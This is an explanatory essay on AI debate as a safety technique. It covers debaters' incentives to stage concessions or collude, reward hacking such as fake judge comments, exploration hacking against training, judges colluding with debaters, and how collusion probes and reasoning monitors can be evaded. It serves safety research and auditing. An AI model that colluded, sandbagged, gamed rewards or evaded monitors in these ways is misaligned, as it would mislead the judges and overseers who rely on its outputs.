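If a developer treats agreement as a draw and gives each debater 0.5, the rewards still add up to 1, but an evenly matched debater gives up no expected reward from the debate by conceding. Contesting is worth 0.5 + 0.5V and conceding is worth 0.5 + 0.995V, so conceding is better whenever V is above zero. A fixed total is therefore not enough to discourage concessions unless the debater that concedes also loses.

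*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows how little it can take for debaters to gain from arranging a concession when agreeing is easy. In its mathematical model, several AI agents know which of two answers is true and state their answers one after another. If they all agree, a person must accept the answer, and one agent chosen at random gets the credit. If they disagree, they present evidence, and the person chooses. Each agent values being chosen at 1 and has a small additional stake in whether the person ends up right or wrong.

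Suppose the truth is slightly easier to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the person to be wrong. Two agents will both tell the truth, because the second could expose a lie by the first and take all the credit. Three agents will all lie, because the answer that two agents support wins, and the third will side with the lie if the first two disagree. The second agent can therefore make the lie win, so the first has no reason to tell the truth.

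In the three-agent case, this happens even if the stake is less than a ninth of the value of being chosen. If the truth is harder to argue for and the agents prefer the person to be right, the pattern reverses, and a pair of agents agrees on a falsehood while a group of three agrees on the truth. These results depend on the person weighing evidence without asking why an agent selected it, and being unable to reject a unanimous answer.

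An explicit bonus for agreement can lead debaters to concede even if neither cares about the conclusion. If each receives 0.3 for agreeing, a debater with a one-in-five chance of winning does better by conceding, whichever side is right.

Penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate can also discourage them from pointing out real flaws. In an example adapted from a discussion among AI safety researchers, B notices a fatal flaw in A's case that is hard to explain. If B keeps quiet, it wins half the time. If B points out the flaw, there is a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and otherwise B wins 55% of the time. If a confused judge declares a draw, which counts as half a win, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.545, so B should do it. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.495, which is less than the 0.5 B gets by keeping quiet.

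Some researchers nevertheless want debaters to cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes competing debaters that misled the judge with fake evidence and overconfident claims, or repeated each other nearly word for word. The paper proposes rewarding each debater for how much its message reduces uncertainty about the right answer. B could then earn a reward by honestly conceding that an argument is sound. But a developer must know the right answer to calculate this reward, and debate is meant for questions whose answers the developer doesn't know. If the developer instead rewarded debaters for increasing the judge's confidence, both could earn rewards by making the judge confident in a false answer.

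### One network, many debates

Developers often train a single network to play both sides. Its two rewards add up to 1 whichever side wins, so a network that valued only their total would have no reason to prefer arguing to conceding. If it also valued the conclusion, contesting would be worth 1 + 0.5V and conceding 1 + 0.995V, so conceding would be better whenever V was above zero, instead of only when it was above 1.01.

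Training can counter this by crediting each message only with the reward of the side that wrote it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) used this approach. The same network played both the critic and its opponent, but when it wrote as the critic, training reinforced whatever helped the critic win.

Debaters who want something besides winning can trade concessions across repeated debates. Suppose A and B each value a different conclusion at V = 0.1, and their debates alternate between the two conclusions. Neither would concede if they debated only once. But if each concedes when the other's preferred conclusion is being debated, both still win half their debates, and each gets its preferred conclusion accepted 99.5% of the time instead of 50%.

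The debater whose turn it is to concede could cheat by contesting, which would earn it 0.5 immediately. If cheating ends the trade for good, the trade holds only when the chance of another debate with the same partner is above 1/(1 + 0.99V), which is about 91% here. Changing partners or erasing the debaters' memories should therefore make such trades harder to sustain.

### Where an outside goal could come from

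A debater may acquire a goal like this by accident. If a judge rewarded it by pressing a button throughout training, it may have learned to pursue the button press, the electrical signal or something else that always came with winning. If two debaters learned different substitutes for winning, the same outcome might satisfy both.

Even debaters with opposite goals can want the same verdict if they disagree about the facts. Suppose A wants the homeowner to save money and B wants the homeowner to lose money. If A expects the heat pump to lower the bill and B expects it to raise the bill, both will want the judge to accept the heat pump. Copies of one network should rarely disagree in this way.

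*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a more general version of the payoff model, in which a debater's payoff is Φ + λΨ. Φ is 1 for a win, Ψ measures some other effect of the debate, and λ is the weight the debater gives that effect. V is the special case in which Ψ measures the judge's acceptance of a particular conclusion.

Holland and colleagues are mainly concerned with a debater that wins honestly but picks the winning argument that best serves its other goal. It can do this without losing any reward, so any λ above zero is enough, whereas a debater that concedes gives up its chance of winning. A debater with a weak outside goal is therefore more likely to choose winning arguments that serve that goal than to concede.

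### Collusion in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

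The case relies on training to correct a debater that holds back. If B doesn't mention a flaw in A's argument, it earns less than it would have by pointing the flaw out. During training, the model tries different replies and the better-rewarded ones become more likely, so B should learn to expose flaws. The training reward includes the 1 for winning but not V, so training should gradually weaken any habit that makes B win less often.

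This can only work if B sometimes tries the better reply. If B mentions the flaw once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one that training can reinforce, but the chance falls to 0.1% if B mentions it once in a million. A model could deliberately avoid the reply to keep training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform could resist later training, and that leading models could reason about suppressing their own exploration when they knew enough about the training.

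Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One idea is to measure how well a trusted model does when it keeps the best of many attempts, which sets a minimum for what the debater should be able to find. Another is to keep training one debater against a frozen opponent. If the opponent's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the opponent had not been avoiding better strategies.

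Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a reliable guarantee and call this "a major gap". They also say it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to training the debaters to play their best strategies. Overall, they consider the argument "not strong with current techniques".

The judge is another weakness. In the safety case, an AI model imitates human judges, and Buhl and colleagues worry that it could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. If the judge ruled against B whenever B exposed a flaw, B would get no reward for exposing flaws, and more exploration would not help. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception. They leave open whether a sufficiently capable judge could pass such a test, but hope that the safeguards against dishonest debaters will also work on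 judges.

They raise a similar concern about the research agent after training. The developers would reset it regularly so that separate runs couldn't plan together, but the runs might still coordinate because they come from the same underlying system. Two debaters with no shared memory could coordinate for the same reason.

### What newer protocols guarantee

Recent theoretical work has focused on obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into parts so difficult that neither side can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a zero-sum game in which the debaters have different jobs. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one to continue with and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.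 After several rounds, human judgement settles the last claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its smaller claims are unlikely to overturn it. They also prove that for every strategy Alice could use, some Bob using comparable computing effort can stop her from gaining, on average, from wrong answers. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

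The second proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to produce him. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average reward, which stays below a known level if she often gives wrong answers. This test depends on Bob trying to win. If he instead tried to get Alice's conclusion accepted, his poor estimates could raise her reward, and developers might mistake the higher reward for a sign that training had succeeded.

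*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol with a stronger guarantee. Under it, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best way to win whatever the other does. This holds for every question, not just on average.

In their example, a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she counted as support, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she misdescribed. If Alice had said that only 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and she would lose for relying on such a fragile argument.

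Alice then has to defend the claim Bob picked by splitting it into smaller ones, and a human checks the claim left at the end. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim in each of d rounds, he catches a false original claim with probability at least ρ^−d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is one in 64, so about 190 independent runs would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

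Bob doesn't have to know which papers Alice has described wrongly, but he does have to pick at random in the prescribed way. If he wanted the claim accepted, he might not do so, because honesty is the dominant strategy only for a debater trying to win. Picking requires no judgement about which claims are true, so a developer could perhaps have ordinary software do it, which would make a colluding Bob much less able to help Alice.

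In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater. They point out that debate assumes two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful. In their protocols, a single system proves its answer to a verifier who consults human judgement or a database only a few times. The system therefore has no opponent with whom to arrange a concession. But these protocols work only for certain problems, such as those where a few wrong human judgements wouldn't change the answer. Earlier work showed that no such protocol can cover every problem.

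### Training against an opponent

These proofs describe what the best debaters would do. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results from training real ones. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class network played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

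For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob. She learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting fake judge comments, and her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's votes reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice alone and training on the correct answers. The analysis treated several answers to the same question as independent, so the two-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than reported.

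Early in training, Bob often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward for attacking them, and after training he behaved the same way with or without those instructions. His behavior matches what the zero-sum argument predicts, and it means that the reward discourages honest concessions as well as arranged ones.

If honest concessions become rare, even a little staging makes concessions hard to trust. Suppose a trained debater concedes to 2% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. If another 1% of debates end in a staged concession regardless of whether the claim is true, the ratio falls to 2.7.

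Strong opposition also caused problems. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of his criticism, Bob won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text. Kenton and colleagues had to restrict him to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors. Preliminary runs that loosened the opposition, either by allowing draws or by using a critic that did not train alongside Alice, did no better than training without Bob.

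In the run closest to a staged concession, both debaters had instructions to mislead a weakened judge. Alice had to give wrong answers, and Bob had to defend them and attack any right ones. Early in training, Bob sometimes conceded to plainly faulty mathematics. As training continued, Alice ignored her instructions and solved the problems properly, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate with that judge. But the judge made more mistakes, because Bob kept claiming errors that did not exist.

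Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, since the debaters' bad intentions came from a prompt. A model that acquired such a goal in earlier training might be harder to correct, particularly if it also avoided exploring better-rewarded replies. In a shorter account, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that already misaligned debaters could easily collude to fool the judge. Their approach is to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude and train them in a way that keeps collusion from developing.

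## Telling arranged concessions from real ones

Training well-behaved debaters, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose, would not stop an operator from writing a concession into a prompt. Anyone who relies on a concession therefore needs a way to check whether it was arranged, and the transcript is rarely enough to tell.

Suppose operators stage a tenth of all exchanges, and honest models concede in 36% of theirs, roughly GPT-4o's rate in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. When B concedes, the owner's estimate of the chance that an operator staged the concession should then rise from 10% to only 24%. The wording adds little evidence, because the same model can write both staged and honest concessions. B might give the arrangement away, for example by accepting an answer that A hasn't given yet, but agents seldom reveal one so plainly. In one environment used in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion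 Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), agents colluded without being told to, and they put the coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes.

The available checks therefore bring in information from outside the transcript. Few of them have direct evidence behind them.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
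| Audit | Claims whose truth the auditor knows | Concession rates for true and false claims | Tests on unscripted models only |
| Replay | A's arguments and a fresh model | How often the concession recurs | Tests on unscripted models only |
| Private questions | One question to each system, before and after | Whether private and public answers match | Tests of related methods |
| Blind judging | Transcripts without the concession | How far the concession moves the verdict | Proposal |
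| Naming the decisive point | B's reason for conceding | A statement the judge can check | Test of a looser rule |
| New opponent | The claim B has accepted | Whether it survives another challenge | Proposal |
| Collusion monitor | Agents' messages or internal activity | A suspicion score | Tests on collusion without concessions |
| Disclosure or warning | A notice to readers | More resistance, if it works | Tests of warnings about ordinary messages |

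### Audits with known answers

An auditor can slip claims already known to be true or false into those that A and B discuss, then count how often B concedes. Suppose the auditor uses 100 true claims and 100 false ones. If B concedes on 60 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a concession should raise belief that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.86. If B concedes on 62 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones, the ratio is about 1.4, and belief should rise only to 0.58.

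The false claims account for nearly all the difference. A system that honestly concedes to 60 true claims and 10 false ones would concede to 62 and 45 if an operator staged 5% of the exchanges about true claims and 39% of those about false ones. A habit of agreeing could produce the same counts. Readers can't tell from the audit which cause is at work, but they don't need to know if they only want to decide how much weight to give B's concession.

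With this many claims, the 95% interval runs from 3.3 to 11 for the ratio of 6, and from 1.06 to 1.8 for the ratio of 1.4, so the audit would easily distinguish the two systems. It would work badly for a debater that rarely concedes. If B concedes to one false claim in a thousand, 100 false claims have a 90% chance of producing no concessions, in which case the auditor can't calculate a ratio.

The audit requires 200 full exchanges and a reliable set of answers, which a developer or regulator could manage but a homeowner could not. The choice of claims also matters, because an operator who stages only exchanges about heat pumps will pass an audit that covers only other topics.

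Models may also recognise the planted claims. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. It may not have behaved differently as a result. But suppose B spots 80% of the planted claims and concedes honestly on those, at the rates of 60% and 10%, while conceding at rates of 62% and 45% on all other claims. The audit would record concession rates of about 60% and 17%, a ratio of about 3.5, when the ratio outside the audit is 1.4.

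An auditor could avoid this problem by using real exchanges and waiting for the outcome. A year after homeowners install their heat pumps, the auditor could compare their bills with what B accepted. B would have had no planted question to spot, though the auditor would learn nothing about the owners who decided against a pump.

### Replaying the argument

In a replay, the auditor gives A's arguments to a fresh copy of B that has no instruction to concede. If the copy concedes in nine runs out of ten, B's concession was unremarkable, and the chance that it was staged is about 11%. If the copy concedes in only one run out of ten, the chance is about 53%. Both figures assume that operators stage a tenth of exchanges. An operator who ran an honest exchange many times and published only the run in which B conceded would look equally suspicious.

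A single replay proves little, because models can answer identical requests differently, as GPT-4o did for Hao and colleagues.

The auditor can also remove A's reasons and leave only its conclusion. If B still concedes, the reasons probably didn't cause the concession. In Hao and colleagues' comparison of unscripted copies of GPT-4o, seeing the other copies' answers raised the share of changed answers by 7 to 10 percentage points over reconsidering alone, and seeing their reasons as well raised it by about 4 more. On the exam questions, 55% of the answers that changed after a copy saw only the other copies' answers also changed when it reconsidered alone. The auditor therefore needs a third version, in which B answers again without input from A.

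Replays take little effort, and the homeowner can run a rough one by pasting A's case into a chatbot from another company. A different developer's model is less likely to share B's blind spots, but it may concede more or less readily than B, so its concession rate is weaker evidence of what B would have done. Either way, a replay measures whether an argument persuades models, so a false claim backed by a detailed, plausible argument could pass every run.

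### Asking each system in private

An auditor can ask A and B separately, before and after the exchange, how likely the claim is to be true. If B privately gives the heat pump claim 75% before raising any objections, its scepticism was feigned. If it gives 30% both before and after but tells A that it is convinced, the concession was staged. Honest persuasion would produce a rise from 30% to 75%, but so could a habit of agreeing.

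The questions take almost no effort to ask, but the setting affects the answers. Inside the original conversation, B still has its operator's instructions and may keep playing its part. A fresh copy without those instructions shows how the model usually answers, but not what B took from the exchange, so it makes sense to ask both.

In Qian's experiment, models often reported strong agreement without changing their answers, so the private answer is worth having. More generally, *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that monitors did better when they could ask a model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies. But a model with something to hide can also lie in private, and an operator who controls access to B can script its private answers as well as its public ones.

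### Hiding the concession from the judge

Blind judging measures how much a concession sways the judge, not how the debaters behave. One judge reads the whole exchange, and a second reads the same objections and replies without debater B's "I am convinced". Suppose the first judge gives the claim an 85% chance of being true and the second gives it 60%. If an audit has found that B is 1.4 times as likely to concede when a claim is true as when it is false, the concession should have raised 60% only to about 68%. The first judge's estimate is therefore about 17 points too high.

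With planted claims, the auditor can measure directly how much a concession harms judges' accuracy. Suppose judges who don't see the concession accept 75 of 100 true claims and 45 of 100 false ones, while judges who see it accept 85 true claims and 70 false ones. The concession has led judges to accept 10 more true claims but 25 more false ones, so their accuracy has fallen from 65% to 57.5%.

An oversight procedure could go further and hide every concession from the judge. The judge would lose little at a ratio of 1.4, but would lose good evidence at a ratio of 6. Deleting only the sentence in which B concedes may not be enough, because B's objections stop and A may thank B for its open mind. A judge could then guess that B conceded unless the auditor cuts the exchange earlier.

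### Rules for a debater that concedes

A protocol could require B to name the point that led it to concede, in a form the judge can check. B might cite A's statement that a heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. The owner can check that against the prices on a fuel bill. If a unit of electricity costs four times as much as a unit of gas, the pump will cost more to run than an ordinary gas boiler, so B conceded too soon.

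Jiang and colleagues' debaters followed a looser version of this rule when they listed their points of conflict, and they still agreed on many wrong answers. But their judge had instructions not to rely on its own knowledge, so it could not check much. A script can also get around the rule by having B cite a point that is true, easy to verify and irrelevant to the question, such as the pump's low noise.

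A protocol could also bring in a new opponent, C, whenever B concedes. Suppose C finds a convincing flaw in 60% of false claims and wrongly appears to find one in 10% of true claims. True claims then survive 90% of the time and false ones 40%. Survival therefore favors the claim being true by a likelihood ratio of 2.25, even if B's concession provided no evidence. The rule also weakens B's motive for arranging a concession, because conceding no longer ends the challenge to A's claim.

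This protection requires another debate after every concession. It disappears if the operator chooses C, and shrinks if C is a copy of B. An opponent rewarded for attacking may also defeat true claims. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Bob tried to do this after training.

### Monitors for collusion

Researchers have put more work into detecting collusion among agents than into any of these protocol rules. Rose and colleagues used probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its words. They trained the probes on committees in which some agents had secret instructions to collude, then tested them on other tasks, including a blackjack game in which colluding agents passed card counts through hidden signals in their public messages.

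On that game, the best method for each of four open models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen colluding group as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Claude Sonnet, given transcripts and a few examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The probes generalized only partly to collusion that arose without instructions.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue that such scores mostly reflect which agents received an instruction. In their main task, groups of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. In some groups, a hidden subset had instructions to push the option that the evidence didn't support. Mohsin and Rahman added agents who received the same instructions along with a note that they had declined. A probe built to the published design could not distinguish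 these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46, where 0.5 is chance).

They also scored every attempt before the vote. After the vote, a rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option reached 0.99 on successful collusion, but that was too late to prevent it. The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts each monitor caught before the vote, at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of 1,900 non-colluding groups. The last column assumes that one group in a hundred colludes.

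| Monitor | Attempts caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Best reader of agents' public positions | 5% | 5% |
| Probe built to the published design | 6% | 6% |
| AI judges reading the discussion | 10–25% | 9–20% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% | 17% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse | 45% | 31% |
| Probe trained to separate colluders from refusers and other honest agents | 86% | 46% |

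The monitors that read only text had little evidence of collusion to use, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. The most successful probe had mostly been detecting the secret instructions. Its score for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed those instructions and the private messages from the model's input.

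That weakness matters less for a scripted concession, since the instruction is what makes the concession staged. Yuu gave in because of a replacement prompt, so a probe that detects such prompts would detect the cause. But an auditor with access to a model's internal activity can usually read its prompt too, so it would be simpler to require operators to log every prompt and show the log to an auditor on request. This requirement would have exposed Yuu's script at once, but it wouldn't catch an operator who falsifies the log, or debaters that learned to collude in training and have no incriminating prompt.

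Mohsin and Rahman tested something close to that last case by training a collusive goal into some agents' weights. The instruction-detecting probe almost always scored these agents as more suspicious than agents without the goal (0.995), but its alarm threshold no longer worked. It flagged every group with the trained-in goal and also 21% to 28% of the groups without it. The probe trained on agents' choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the goal.

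Detection also gets worse when agents know about the monitor. With one way of combining the agents' scores, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. All these agents were fairly small open models, and none staged a concession, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a probe would work on A and B.

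An auditor can also look for collusion's effect on outcomes. *Colosseum* (2026) measures collusion as a departure from the objective a group is supposed to pursue. It can therefore distinguish agents that collude unprompted from agents that are prompted to collude but barely affect the outcome. In a debate, the equivalent would be a judge reaching fewer correct verdicts than is normal with honest debaters. Measuring this again requires questions with known answers.

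### Reading the debaters' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a debater planning to concede at the third turn might mention the plan in that reasoning. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* reported that most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor, and that reinforcement learning had not made them materially harder to monitor.

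A year later the outlook is worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. For instance, 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through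 their reasoning as they scale.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out. Deciding to concede takes very little reasoning, so a capable debater could probably do it without writing anything down. Reasoning that mentions an arrangement is strong evidence of one, but reasoning that mentions none is weaker evidence against one each year. If the written reasoning revealed half of all staged concessions, finding nothing in it would lower the owner's estimate of staging from 24% to 13%. If it revealed a tenth, the estimate would fall only to 22%.

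### Disclosure and warnings for the public

Most readers can't audit B or inspect its activations, but a website could list who made each system and who runs it. Systems with the same maker may share blind spots. If the same party runs both, it could have scripted both sides, so readers should give B's agreement less weight, though B's refusal to agree would still count against the claim.

No published experiment seems to have tested such a notice on a staged concession. Some of Lee and Lee's participants resisted once they suspected that somebody had arranged the agents' switches, which is mildly encouraging. An operator who stages concessions has no reason to disclose this voluntarily, so the notice would have to come from the platform or be required by law.

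There is much more evidence on warning people that someone is about to try to persuade them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 studies that compared warned and unwarned people who had received the same message. On average, warned people moved 0.38 standard deviations less towards the message's position. Wood and Quinn also cite William Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies, which found a similar result (r = 0.18).

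If 50 in 100 unwarned readers would order a heat pump and keenness follows a bell curve, a warning with the average effect would cut that to about 35. That is more than twice the advantage O'Keefe found for answering objections. But in six studies that varied how much the topic mattered to participants, warnings had an effect of −0.92 on topics with immediate personal consequences and −0.01 on the rest. A homeowner about to spend thousands should be in the more responsive group, while a casual reader probably wouldn't react to the warning.

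Wood and Quinn propose that warned people use the time before the message to rehearse their own views and prepare counterarguments. In three studies, distracting people between the warning and the message removed the warning's effect. A small label above a long, lively exchange between A and B might therefore have no effect.

Warnings can also backfire before the message arrives. In 20 studies that measured attitudes before the message, warned people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. The shift was larger when they expected an expert, and Wood and Quinn suggest that people agree early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift was temporary and largely vanished when experimenters cancelled the message. The Stanford Center on Longevity, summarising related work by the same researchers, advises against wording that threatens people's self-image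 and recommends prompting them to think about specific aspects of the issue. A warning such as "One company runs both systems and may have chosen the ending, so check your electricity price" would follow that advice better than "Don't be fooled by AI".

These findings may not carry over to a staged concession. Wood and Quinn left out studies whose messages argued both sides, as A and B do between them. They also covered only messages that opposed participants' existing views, while many homeowners who ask about heat pumps already want one. A warning that makes people resist a message will make them resist it even when it is true. To reduce over-trust without creating undue distrust, a notice would have to lower belief in false claims more than in true ones, and the pooled results don't show whether warnings do that.

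Timing also matters, because a later correction leaves much of the original impression in place. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that misinformation continued to influence people after a correction, with effects of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. This lasting influence was stronger when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation. A homeowner who had spent an evening working out why B was right to concede would already have such reasons when a notice at the bottom of the page revealed that one company ran both systems.
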